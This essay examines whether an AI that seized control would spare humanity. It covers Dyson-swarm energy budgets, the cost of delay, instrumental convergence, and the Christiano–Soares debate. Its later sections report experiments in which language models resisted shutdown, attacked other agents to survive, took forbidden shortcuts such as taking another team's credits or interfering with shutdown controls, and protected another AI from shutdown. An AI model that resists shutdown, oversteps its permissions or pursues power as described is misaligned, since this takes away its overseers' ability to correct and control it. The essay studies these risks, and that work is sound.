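Suppose an AI grew all of humanity's food indoors, and the lamps and crops together turned 1 percent of the electricity into food. Feeding everyone would take 80 terawatts. People now use about 20 terawatts for everything else, so the total would be 100 terawatts, less than a thousandth of Earth's sunlight. If the AI feared a rebellion, it could give each person a guard that used 1,000 watts of computing, which would add only 8 terawatts. Christiano thought that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make serious trouble from people extremely unlikely using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

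Earth's matter would be worth more to an AI than the sunlight that falls on it. The planet has only 3 millionths of the Sun's mass, but it has about half the rock and metal in the four inner planets. Pulling it apart against its own gravity would take about 2.5 × 10^32 joules, which is about a week of the Sun's output. Mercury would take less than a hundredth of that energy, so an AI would have good reason to start there.

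### A swarm made from Mercury

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how machines might turn Mercury into a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors around the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to show how easily a civilisation could reach other galaxies. In their design, half of Mercury becomes mirrors, enough to enclose the Sun at Mercury's distance in a layer equivalent to half a millimetre of iron.

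The machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. From the paper's assumptions, the growth goes roughly like this.

1. The panels catch 9 gigawatts of sunlight. A third becomes useful power, and a tenth of that, 300 megawatts, goes into throwing material off the planet.
2. Each kilogram needs 9 megajoules to escape, so the machines launch about 33 kilograms a second, or 5 billion kilograms in five years.
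3. Half of this is suitable for collectors. At about 4 kilograms per square metre, it makes some 670 square kilometres of them.
4. Making the collectors and moving them into position takes five years. They then supply power for the next round.

If each round multiplies the collectors' area by 670, six rounds are enough to surround the Sun. In Armstrong and Sandberg's own calculation, Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass removed in the last four years. They add that the details matter little as long as the energy from new collectors can be used to make more.

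Sunlight on Earth would stay nearly normal for about three decades and then mostly disappear over the next few years, because most of the material leaves at the end and takes another five years to become collectors.

Earth would go dark, but it might not freeze. The collectors would have to get rid of their heat, and if they gave it off evenly in all directions, Earth would receive about as much energy as it does now, but as infrared. Plants can't grow on infrared, so crops and forests would die even if the oceans stayed liquid.

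To prevent this, an AI could leave a gap for Earth's light. But Earth goes round the Sun once a year, so a fixed gap would have to run all the way round the swarm. Seen from the Sun, Earth is only 0.000085 radians wide (about 0.005 degrees). If w is that width and r is the radius of the swarm, the gap's share of the swarm is

(2πr × rw) / (4πr²) = w/2 ≈ 4 × 10^−5,

or 4 parts in 100,000. That is nearly 100,000 times Earth's share of the sunlight, because at any moment almost all of the gap faces empty space. A moving gap avoids the waste. Each collector turns edge-on as it passes between Earth and the Sun, then turns back and carries on working, and the loss falls to 4.5 parts in 10 billion again.

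These figures treat the Sun as a point, which makes the gaps too small. The Sun is 1.4 million kilometres across, and Earth gets light from its whole face. A gap at Mercury's distance would have to be about 860,000 kilometres wide to keep all of that face visible from Earth.

| Share of the swarm | If the Sun were a point | With the Sun at its real size |
|---|---|---|
| Moving gap | 4.5 in 10 billion | 1.4 in 100,000 |
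| Fixed gap | 4 in 100,000 | 7 in 1,000 |

Most of the light that goes through the larger holes misses Earth, and the AI could catch it with more collectors farther out. With careful design, it could therefore still give up as little as 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. With a moving gap, a collector in the plane of Earth's orbit would have to turn edge-on for about six and a half hours every 116 days.

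### Why delay may cost more than sunlight

An AI that has just taken over will start without a Dyson swarm, on Earth, where all the mines, factories and power stations are. Its fastest way to grow may be to ruin the planet. Christiano thought this danger was more plausible and much more important than the danger from a Dyson swarm.

Pollution might be avoidable, but heat is harder to avoid. Nearly all the power that machines use ends up as heat, and Earth can shed extra heat only by getting warmer. Roughly,

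new temperature = 288 × (1 + waste heat / absorbed sunlight)^(1/4).

Temperatures here are in kelvins. Earth's surface now averages 288 K (15°C). Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight and reflects the rest. The formula leaves out feedbacks, such as extra water vapour in the air, that would probably make the warming worse.

Suppose power use starts at 20 terawatts and doubles every 1.2 years, the doubling time in Binder's model once building and delivery take time.

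| Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Growth in power use | Warming | Time to get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 times | 0.7°C | 7 years |
| 10% | 600 times | 7°C | 11 years |
| 100% | 6,000 times | 54°C | 15 years |

Solar panels on the ground would add less heat than nuclear power, because the ground would have absorbed most of that light anyway. But they would have to cover the land where people live and grow crops.

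An AI that wanted to keep Earth habitable would therefore have to move its growth into space after about six doublings. That looks feasible, because by then it would have 1,200 terawatts of power. Lifting a kilogram clear of Earth's gravity takes 63 megajoules, so if the AI used 1 percent of its power for launches and wasted 99 percent of that, it could still send up nearly 2 tonnes a second. A square kilometre of collectors like those in the Mercury design weighs about 4,000 tonnes, so launching it would take a little over half an hour. The mining machines would weigh more, but the AI would have plenty of energy to launch them.

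The delay would come from the mines and factories the AI chose not to build on Earth. Christiano guessed that sparing people would slow the AI down by "more like a month than a year", and put the whole gain from killing them at between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. If AI advanced as fast as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects, which he found implausible, he thought the slowdown would be hours or days. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimated that keeping people alive would probably delay industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, and would take well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach.

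Neither of them derives the one-month delay. It depends on how soon an AI could build factories in space, and nobody has tried to build one there. But the conversion from a delay to a share of resources can be checked.

### Galaxies going out of reach

The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so galaxies are steadily passing beyond the reach of anything that leaves Earth. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls the region that can still be reached the affectable universe. Its radius in light years is

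R = ∫ dt / a(t), from now to the infinite future,

where t is time in years and a(t) is the scale of the universe compared with today. Ord gets 16.5 billion light years, and *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) gives 16.6 billion. The radius shrinks by about one light year a year, and about three galaxies a year go out of reach.

Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share lost each year is three times the share by which the radius shrinks:

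3 / (16.5 × 10^9) ≈ 1.8 × 10^−10.

That is one part in 5.5 billion, close to the one part in five billion given by Ord (2020), in *The precipice*.

| Delay | Share of reachable resources lost |
|---|---|
| 2 days | 1 in a trillion |
| 1 month | 15 in a trillion |
| 1 year | 180 in a trillion |
| 5.5 years | 1 in a billion |

Christiano's range of a trillionth to a billionth corresponds to a delay of two days to five and a half years, and a month is well within that range. Greenblatt's figure would hold even if the delay lasted a year.

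These losses are for travel at the speed of light. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes launched at half that speed could reach galaxies about 4 billion light years away. Each year of delay shortens their range by at most half a light year, so the AI would lose at most one part in 2.7 billion a year.

An AI that wants other galaxies would lose more from even a very short delay than from leaving Earth its sunlight. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes launched at 99 percent of the speed of light could reach about 4 billion galaxies. If each has as many stars as the Milky Way, they contain about 10^21 stars, and Earth gets less than a billionth of the light from one of them. The AI would lose as much from a delay of less than a tenth of a trillionth of a second as from giving up Earth's sunlight.

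An AI that could never leave the solar system, however, would lose about 27 times as much by letting Earth keep its sunlight as by being delayed a month. The Sun has about five billion years left, and a month is only 17 trillionths of that.

Bostrom (2003) described the loss from delay in absolute terms, citing a speculative estimate that every century of waiting loses at least 10^46 potential human lives in our galactic supercluster alone. Ord, in *The precipice*, accepts that whole galaxies are slipping away but thinks the relative loss matters. His measure seems right for an AI that would give people a fixed share of everything it could have. But a month's delay also loses a quarter of a galaxy, and an AI that gave people no weight would have no reason to consider that small.

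Ord warns that his limits assume the universe's expansion will keep accelerating, which is the standard view but not settled. If it doesn't, the figures would have to be recalculated.

### An intact Earth, shelters or uploads

Of the ways an AI could keep people alive, Greenblatt ranks leaving Earth intact as the one that takes the most resources, but guesses that even this would take less than a billionth of what the AI has. Boiling the oceans and keeping people in shelters would take less, because industry outside could then grow without regard to the heat it produces. Keeping people only as uploads, digital copies of their brains that run as software, might take about a trillionth or even less.

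Uploads would be easier to store than to run. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a brain's connections would fill about 100 terabytes, and that a diamond made from two kinds of carbon atom could store 5 × 10^22 bits per gram. One gram would hold about 62 million people, so everyone alive would fit in 130 grams. If each running upload used 20 watts, as a living brain does, eight billion would need 160 gigawatts, a fifth of what their bodies use now.

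Most of the resources needed to upload humanity would probably go to scanning everyone. A trillionth of the AI's resources is equivalent to a two-day delay, so Greenblatt's figure leaves very little time for factories to switch to making scanners. He counts uploading as survival only if the person agrees to it or would be fine with it on reflection.

If an AI would leave Earth intact because doing so takes few resources, it would have more reason to keep people in a shelter instead, and even more reason to keep only 130 grams of diamond.

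### Impatience and races

The cost of delay stays small only if the AI can wait. Suppose it values everything a little less the later it comes, at a rate r per year. Waiting for a time T then loses it a share

1 − e^(−rT) ≈ r × T.

Greenblatt says a very small amount of care may not be enough if the AI is so impatient that it would lose much more than one part in a million of what it values by waiting a month. An AI could be that impatient with a low discount rate. At about 0.001 percent a year, a month's delay loses one part in a million, and economists commonly use several percent to evaluate roads and power stations. At 3 percent, an AI would lose 0.25 percent of everything it valued by waiting a month, more than a hundred million times the loss from cosmic expansion.

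The AI would also care almost nothing about other galaxies, since they would take millions of years to reach. It would mostly want what it could get in the next few decades, and in the first of those decades nearly everything within its reach would be on Earth. The fact that Earth holds only a tiny share of the universe's resources would therefore give it very little reason to spare the planet.

Greenblatt points out that an AI's impatience also makes a takeover less likely. If much of what the AI stood to gain would lose its value before the takeover succeeded, the AI would have less reason to try and might prefer a deal that people could offer straight away.

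Rival AIs could be a more serious problem. Christiano thought conflict between them was the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. A few days' delay hardly affects the total that the AIs can eventually get, but it can greatly change which of them gets it.

Take two equally powerful AIs whose industries double every D months. One stops for T months to protect people, and the other doesn't. When both are growing again, the careful AI's share of the total is

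1 / (1 + 2^(T/D)).

| Doubling time | Careful AI's share after a one-month delay |
|---|---|
| 1.2 years | 48.8% |
| 3 months | 44% |
| 1 month | 33% |
| 1 week | 5% |

If factories are as fast as Binder expects, the careful AI would lose about one percentage point. That is far more than a billionth, though an AI that cared a fair amount might accept it. With the tiny self-copying machines that Davidson and Hadshar imagined, the careful AI would lose nearly everything. Even a one-point gap could be fatal if the larger AI used its lead to destroy the smaller one.

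The rivals could avoid this by agreeing to limit industry on Earth, much as countries agree on fishing quotas. A delay that slowed them all equally would leave their shares unchanged. Greenblatt therefore worries only about races in which the AIs can't coordinate and any AI that protected people would lose a substantial share. He also notes that an AI that doesn't want to expand would help little unless it could restrain those that do.

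The danger is probably greatest early on. *Space races*, a follow-up to the Mercury design, examines whether rivals racing to settle the universe would burn most of their resources to go faster. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a finished Dyson swarm could power launches to every reachable galaxy with at most six hours of its output. An AI with such a swarm would gain almost nothing in that race by stripping Earth as well, but one whose factories were all still on Earth might gain a great deal.

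### Data centres in orbit

Some AI computing may move into space before any takeover. On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission, the American regulator, conditionally approved part of SpaceX's plan for up to a million data-centre satellites, called Starmind, and put off deciding the rest (EconoTimes, *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan*, 2026). The first are to be in orbit by 2033 (Aviation Week, *FCC Greenlights SpaceX Plan For Orbital Data Centers*, 2026). They would be 70 to 75 metres in size and fly 500 to 1,002 kilometres up (Szondy, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, 2026).

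Other companies are spending money on the idea too. On 1 December Nvidia unveiled Kyber Galaxy, a version of its Vera Rubin AI computers that it and SpaceX redesigned for space (Jewett, 2026, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*). Google has booked a rocket from Blue Origin for the satellites of its Project Suncatcher (Jewett, 2026, *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin*). The start-up Starcloud raised another $250 million in August, at a valuation of $2.3 billion (Jewett, 2026, *Starcloud Adds $250M to Series A at a $2.3B Valuation*).

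Musk told Patel in February that space would be by far the cheapest place to put AI within 36 months, and that in five years SpaceX would be launching a few hundred gigawatts of AI computing capacity a year. On TheZvi, Mowshowitz answered "No" to the first forecast and cited prediction market odds of 19 percent.

Even the full million satellites would barely change the calculations about sunlight. According to *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* (Heffernan, 2026), they could carry 175 gigawatts of computing. That is about a third of average electricity use in the United States, but only a millionth of the sunlight that reaches Earth. That power would have to double 51 times to match the Sun's output. If every satellite were a solid square 75 metres across and all of them passed in front of the Sun at once, they would block about 0.004% of Earth's sunlight.

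Computers in orbit could make more difference to heat. A satellite gives off most of its heat to space, so an AI could run far more computers there than on the ground without warming the planet. But the chips, solar panels and rockets would still come from factories on Earth, so an AI that gave up some of those factories to spare people would still be delayed.

Moving factories off Earth might shorten the delay an AI would face if it spared the planet. Elon Musk has talked about making AI satellites on the Moon from local silicon, at first with chips from Earth, and sending a billion or even ten billion tons of them into deep space each year. An AI that took over after people had built such an industry would already have much of what it needed to grow away from Earth, so protecting the planet might delay it by days instead of a month. But it would also have less to lose by wrecking Earth,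 since it would no longer depend on the mines and power stations there.

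## Why an indifferent AI might take Earth even if sparing it is cheap

A short proof shows why an AI that is truly indifferent to people might take Earth even if sparing it would mean giving up less than a billionth of the AI's resources.

Let W be all the resources the AI could have, and c the amount it gives up by sparing people, after subtracting whatever it would use up in taking Earth. Let V(x) be how well the AI can achieve its goals with resources x, and w the weight it gives to people's survival. Then

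value of sparing people = V(W − c) + w

value of taking Earth = V(W).

1. The AI chooses the option with the higher value.
2. It is indifferent to people, so w = 0.
3. More resources always help it at least a little, so V(W) is greater than V(W − c) whenever c is above zero.
4. Earth is worth more to the AI than it would use up in taking it, so c is above zero.
5. Therefore the AI takes Earth.

The proof works for any W, so it doesn't matter how rich the AI is. It also works if each extra unit of resources matters less than the one before. Suppose V is the natural logarithm of the AI's resources, so that every doubling adds the same 0.69 points. Giving up Earth's share of the sunlight, 4.5 parts in 10 billion, then lowers the AI's score by less than a billionth of a point. But an indifferent AI gets nothing in return, so even that small loss is enough to make it prefer taking the sunlight.

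Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the first four steps. Step 4 is hard to reject, because an AI with spare machines would eventually turn to Earth. Most of the dispute is about whether an AI would give people no weight and whether it would always want more.

### Arnault's $77

Bernard Arnault, who runs the luxury goods company LVMH, had about $170 billion when Yudkowsky wrote his MIRI essay on sunlight. Earth's share of the Sun's light corresponds to $77.18 of that fortune. Yudkowsky argued that Arnault would never notice losing $77 but still wouldn't send it to you just because you asked.

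Yudkowsky meant the comparison narrowly. His point was that what Arnault wants matters far more than his $170 billion. He agreed that Arnault could spend $77 on a single cookie "if he wanted to", and he wasn't claiming that Arnault had never done any good. Similarly, an AI that wanted people to live wouldn't need a large solar system to keep them alive, since a small part of the sunlight that reaches Earth would be enough.

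But rich people do pay for odd things that bring them no profit. Christiano made a similar point about humanity as a whole in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he thought most societies would spend far more than that on protecting the environment, helping aliens or treating fictional characters well.

Yudkowsky answered that even a man who gave his money to random causes would be very unlikely to pick yours. Arnault could pay for about 2.2 billion things at $77 each, and he would have far more than that to choose from.

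That deals with random generosity, but people give to things they have met or heard about, and an AI trained on human writing would know about people before almost anything else. This is a reason to expect the AI to give people some weight, however small, in which case the proof fails at step 2. This familiarity doesn't help if the weight is exactly zero.

### Why so many goals call for more

Step 3 also needs a defence, because it isn't obvious that an AI with an arbitrary goal would always have a use for more resources. The usual defence is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued for it in 2008, and Bostrom developed it in a 2012 paper and in *Superintelligence*. *Instrumental Divergence*, by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, lists the means Bostrom had in mind: survival, keeping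 the same goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

An AI has reason to preserve itself because it can't work towards its goal if it no longer exists. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on this point: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." It also has reason to keep its goal from being changed, since it would then stop working towards the old one. And it has reason to gain intelligence, technology and resources because they all let it achieve more of its goal, whatever that is.

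The AI that calculates digits of pi could always use more computers, spares in case some broke down, and protection from anyone who might switch it off. Bostrom concluded that such an AI would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and to remove potential threats. He added that people are certainly a resource and might be a threat.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives part of this argument a mathematical form. He treats one position as more powerful than another if it lets an agent bring about everything the other would, and other things too. Survival usually counts as more powerful in this sense, because a dead agent can only let events take their course, while a living one can also intervene. Free information also adds to an agent's power, since the agent can always ignore it. Tarsney proves that an agent with any preferences at all is never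 worse off with more of this kind of power, and will sometimes take a risk to get it. He is less sure about resources, because treating money or energy as useful for every possible end requires a good deal of idealisation.

### People as a threat

An indifferent AI might also kill people for its own safety, because they could build a rival superintelligence. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that getting rid of them would probably be easier than watching them. A monitoring system would have to catch every attempt to build a rival, even as people tried to evade it.

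Guarding people would take few resources, though. One commenter pointed out that the guards would be copies of the AIs and robots protecting everything else in the AI's society. People would also find it hard to hide work on a rival AI if building one still took chip plants and large data centres. The ruling AI could shut those down and let people keep their farms and houses. But people might find a way to build a dangerous AI with much less computing power, and then the ruling AI would have to watch them far more closely.

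An indifferent AI could make people nearly harmless by guarding them, but it would have to keep doing so for as long as there were people, perhaps for millions of years. Killing them would be a single task that ended the need for guards, so even an AI with almost nothing to fear from people would have a small reason to do it. The AI would be in no hurry, though, and any small reason to keep people could outweigh this one.

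The danger is much greater from a weaker AI. Christiano thought that such an AI might carry out threats to make people back down, or might be unable to stop them from being a threat without killing them. But a weaker AI is also more likely to need human labour, so it would have to be selective about whom it killed. Soares expects a single AI to gain a decisive lead quickly. If he is right, people would be a serious threat to it for only a short time.

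Christiano thought three things were each more likely to kill people than pure indifference: war between AIs, violence by weak AIs, and an AI with a goal incompatible with human survival.

### An AI that stops at enough

Many people stop working once they have enough money, and developers might build an AI that similarly stopped once it had enough. Such an AI would be a satisficer, meaning that it accepts any option that reaches a set threshold instead of looking for the best one. If a few gigawatts were enough, it would have no use for the rest of the Sun's output, and taking Earth would only be extra work. V would then stop rising, and step 3 of the proof would fail.

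In the MIRI essay, Yudkowsky doubts that companies would settle for an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody. He says OpenAI would call it a failure and build another, and if OpenAI stopped there, a competitor would carry on. Companies want AIs that can cure cancer, and he thinks training on hard problems teaches an AI to keep trying when the obvious approach fails. He cites an OpenAI model that worked around a fault in a security test instead of giving up.

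His other example is Stockfish, a chess program that fights for every pawn although it has no passion for winning. It does this because it searches for moves that lead to a win. Somebody could write a version that gave away pawns whenever it was certain to win anyway, but this would take extra programming.

Yudkowsky also argues that satisficing may not last. A lazy person who could create tireless servants might do so because it took the least effort. Similarly, a satisficer could meet its threshold by building a second AI that has no such limit.

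A satisficer could build an AI that always seeks more, but it has no more reason to do that than to do anything else that is good enough. If it takes the first adequate plan it finds, that plan will usually be something simpler. Over a long time, though, a small chance adds up. If each decision had a one in a thousand chance of leading it to build such an AI, there would be a 63 percent chance of this happening within a thousand decisions, and the new AI would have no reason to turn back into a satisficer.

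A threshold can also fail to limit an AI that wants to be as sure as possible of reaching it. Bostrom described an AI that has to make a fixed number of paperclips and keeps checking whether it has miscounted. Suppose the chance of a mistake starts at one in ten and halves with each recount. An AI satisfied with 99.9 percent certainty would stop after seven recounts, but one that wanted the highest possible certainty would never stop, and would always have a use for better instruments and stronger defences. The threshold therefore has to apply to the AI's confidence as well as to the number of paperclips.

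Developers could also limit a goal in time or place. Gallow imagines a superintelligence that wants only to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Taking over the world first would delay the milk, so gathering resources would be irrational. Most jobs people give to AI are more like fetching milk than calculating pi, and even a search for a cancer cure can have a budget and a deadline.

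But the limit has to cover everything the AI wants. Yudkowsky expects training to produce perhaps a hundred separate wants, and a single unlimited one would be enough to make the AI build a Dyson swarm. If each want had a 95 percent chance of being limited, independently of the others, there would be only a 0.6 percent chance that all hundred were. The wants wouldn't be independent, since the same training would shape all of them, but at least one could easily be unlimited.

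If training leaves an AI with many wants that nobody planned, that could also help people, because one of those wants might concern the people it learned from. Christiano finds it hard to be confident that an AI wouldn't care about people at all, because the process that forms its preferences looks so messy. An AI with many unplanned wants is therefore more likely to want endless resources, but also more likely to care what happens to people, though it might want them to fare badly.

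### Goals drawn at random

Defenders of instrumental convergence often say that a superintelligence could want almost anything. Gallow started from this claim and worked out what a superintelligence called Sia would do if her desires were chosen at random. Each complete way the world might turn out gets an independent random score, and Sia does whatever gives her the highest expected score.

Gallow first argues that even if more resources would be useful to Sia, it may not be rational for her to pursue them. A billion dollars would be useful to most philosophers, but few try to earn it because they would rather have the time and would probably fail.

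If Sia's desires are random and she faces a single choice between two actions, she is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other, whatever the actions are. Gallow found only three biases in more complicated choices. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, to keep her present desires, and to leave herself more choices later.

The last bias looks most like a desire for power. Suppose Sia is offered a different prize each day for ten days, and the game ends when she takes one. The first prize has only a one in ten chance of being her favourite, so nine times out of ten she waits. But wanting more choices isn't the same as wanting to survive. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she lives. Because playing could lead to many more choices, Sia may well play if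 her desires are random.

Gallow concludes that the thesis contains some truth but at best weakly supports the claim that a superintelligence would be catastrophic by default. A bias may make Sia more likely to kill people than to take up gardening, even if she is unlikely to do either.

The calculation does little to rebut the proof about an indifferent AI, because Sia isn't indifferent. Given two worlds that differ only in whether people are alive, she would almost certainly prefer one, and she is equally likely to prefer either. In effect, Gallow rejects step 2. Complete indifference is therefore a special assumption, though even odds that a superintelligence would prefer people dead are hardly reassuring.

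Tarsney replied that instrumental convergence is truer than this suggests, although he agreed that it often doesn't let us predict what an agent will do. In one of his proofs, an agent chooses between two kinds of power over ten possible outcomes. It can rule out any one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely, or it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others.

| | Chance of a good outcome if it rules one out | Chance if it favours one |
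|---|---|---|
| Nine outcomes are good, one is bad | 100% | 92% |
| One outcome is good, nine are bad | 11% | 25% |

An agent that is easy to please would choose the power to rule out the bad outcome, while one that is hard to please would choose the power to make the good outcome more likely. Nobody can tell which an agent would prefer without knowing something about its goals.

Such comparisons matter much less if an agent could gain almost complete power. Tarsney points out that being able to bring about any outcome with certainty is at least as good as any other position, whatever the agent wants. Instrumental convergence therefore predicts more about an AI with a good chance of taking over the world than about one choosing between two modest advantages.

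That supports the idea that an AI would seize power, but it is less useful for predicting what would happen to people afterwards. Once an AI controls nearly everything, killing people adds very little to its power. An indifferent AI might still do it for that small gain. An AI that wanted to keep its options open would have some reason not to, since it couldn't easily undo the killing.

Two other criticisms concern the basic ideas behind the thesis. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and finds that the existing accounts don't support dangerous forms of convergence. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that a rational AI has no general reason to keep its goals, because an AI that has dropped a goal isn't failing to pursue any goal it still has. But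 an AI that wants paperclips and is still deciding whether to change its goal can foresee that the change would mean fewer paperclips. Gallow also found that an AI with random desires would usually have reason to keep them.

### Why most people don't rob banks

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that to show AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, one would have to show that it would pursue power so far, and with so little concern for the consequences, that it would permanently disempower humanity. Showing that power would be useful to it isn't enough. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his own goals, for example, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

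Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state may want power without wanting to destroy all its competitors, partly because it may care at least modestly about their people.

These examples work because the would-be robber and the state both care about others. Without that concern or any fear of being caught, it is much less clear why Thorstad would leave the money in the bank. He has good reason to doubt that AIs will be indifferent, but he doesn't show that an indifferent one would be harmless.

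Thorstad also criticises a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In a simplified version, an AI can end up in one of four states, each with a different value to the AI, and one of them is being switched off. If the values are shuffled at random, being switched off is the best state only a quarter of the time, so the AI usually does best by staying on. With more states, staying on would be best even more often.

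Thorstad responds by adding Dreamland, a large group of harmless states that the AI can enter but never leave. These states might differ only in which sheep the AI counts. If Dreamland has a thousand states and the AI stays active in the real world in only three others, more than 99 percent of shuffles favour Dreamland. If the theorem predicted what AIs would do, developers could make them safe by offering them Dreamland. But if a clever AI would see that all those states are much the same, counting states is not a good way to predict its behaviour.

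He adds that if a person values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, that isn't luck, because their upbringing made it very unlikely that the values would be reversed. Training could do the same for an AI.

Training could also encourage an AI to seek power. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* points out that trainers reward results, and power often helps an AI get them. If trainers punish the power-seeking they notice, they may end up rewarding AIs that seek power discreetly. This is a better argument than counting how many randomly shuffled sets of values favor gaining power, because it concerns how developers build AI.

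Thorstad thinks language models already understand people too well to make the crude mistakes that worry Russell, who imagined an AI giving everyone tumours to test cancer drugs quickly. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But understanding what people want doesn't guarantee that an AI will pursue it. A model's answer about what it would do is also weaker evidence than its behaviour when it has a task to finish and a chance to break the rules.

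### Tests on current models

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language models in a simulated world where every action used energy and any agent that ran out died. They explained the rules in the prompts but didn't tell the models to survive. In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with little energy and no food, and either could kill the other to take its energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83 percent of trials and two Gemini models in 50 percent. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83 percent of trials.

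In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure. When the route was safe, seven of the eight models always obeyed. When the route ran through lethal poison, three of those seven obeyed only a third of the time, although three others still obeyed every time.

All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests only about six trials for each. The wording of the prompt also mattered. GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83 percent to 17 percent when the prompt called the simulation a game. Masumori and Ikegami think the models picked up survival habits from their training text. If so, the models would be imitating people and characters who want to live, and not necessarily working out that survival is useful. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) gives a similar explanation for agents that had no task and fell into cycles of reflecting and planning.

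A better-known experiment came from Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. It gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, counting anything except immediate compliance as a failure. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* gives these results, each from 1,000 runs.

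| Instructions | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown matters more than the maths | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the maths is finished | 100% |

The researchers concluded that the model had mostly been trying to finish the maths and was unsure which instruction took priority. In 89 percent of the cases where it had advance warning and still failed to comply, it considered whether the shutdown was part of the puzzle. Two OpenAI models also complied every time once the instructions were clear. Palisade's clearer instructions had reduced resistance without ending it, and Google DeepMind found that its own wording worked better.

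Readers disagreed about what this meant for instrumental convergence. One argued that a model which resists shutdown to finish its maths is doing exactly what the thesis predicts, and that clear instructions merely outweigh that reasoning for now. He expected training on longer tasks to strengthen that reasoning. Another replied that the experiment was evidence that a model may avoid shutdown when it would interrupt a particular task, but not that it has a general tendency to avoid shutdown. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, likewise attributes such behaviour to the pursuit of goals rather than a survival instinct. The difference might not matter much, though, for an AI with a task that never ended.

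The clearest evidence that models respond to usefulness comes from *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), which tested ten models on seven realistic office and computing jobs, such as keeping a cloud service within its budget or saving the results of a training run before a machine shut down. Each job had an approved method and a shortcut, such as taking another team's credits or interfering with the shutdown controls. Each model did eight versions of every job three times, for 1,680 runs in all.

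The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 percent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The rate depended heavily on the version of the job.

| Version of the job | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, approved method works | 4 |
| The same, but success is critical | 4 |
| Rules about the shortcut are vague | 14 |
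| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, approved method blocked | 37 |

Telling the models that success was critical made no difference, but making the shortcut necessary raised the count from 4 to 37. The models usually tried the approved method first. When it failed, some took credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported that the budget was short and left the job unfinished. Models showed clear signs of suspecting a test in only 11 of the 1,680 runs, though they may have suspected one in other runs without mentioning it.

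Jannes Elstner and colleagues found even less in March 2026, when they looked for models secretly pursuing survival or resources. The rate was close to zero in four realistic settings, except for Gemini 3 Pro Preview in one setting, where it was 3 percent of runs. Prompts designed to make the models more independent and goal-directed could raise the rate sharply, but prompts from real products rarely did. By contrast, Fortune (2026) reported a study in which all seven models tested acted to keep another AI from being shut down.

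These experiments support one part of the case for instrumental convergence. A model can take a forbidden step because it is useful, even if nobody suggested it and the model has no general goal of gaining power. They also show that most current models usually follow clear rules even when breaking them would help, so usefulness alone doesn't determine what an AI does.

They are much weaker evidence about a superintelligence. The models had short tasks and limited tools, and none could have gained anything close to the near-complete power Tarsney considers most tempting. Yudkowsky likewise points out that a friend who seems to have no ambition has never been offered the universe. The models were also not indifferent in the sense the proof requires, because their developers had trained them to follow instructions and avoid harming people.

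Researchers could repeat the tests on each new generation of models, giving the models longer tasks and more freedom. An increase in forbidden shortcuts would be a clear warning, but a decrease would be harder to interpret, because more capable models are likely to be better at recognising a test.

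## Whether a very small amount of care would be enough

If sparing people takes only a billionth of an AI's resources, an AI that valued their survival at two billionths of those resources would spare them. Most of the dispute over what follows a takeover is therefore about whether the AI would care about people at all, and in what way.

Christiano and Soares argued about this in 2023, in the comments on one of Soares's essays. Christiano thought that an AI takeover had about a 50 percent chance of killing billions of people and that humanity should try hard to avoid one. But he objected to how confidently Soares and Yudkowsky predicted that everyone would die. To him, they seemed about 90 percent sure that an AI would give people less than a trillionth of its resources, even though humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed, give weaker creatures far more than that.

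### Christiano's case for a little kindness

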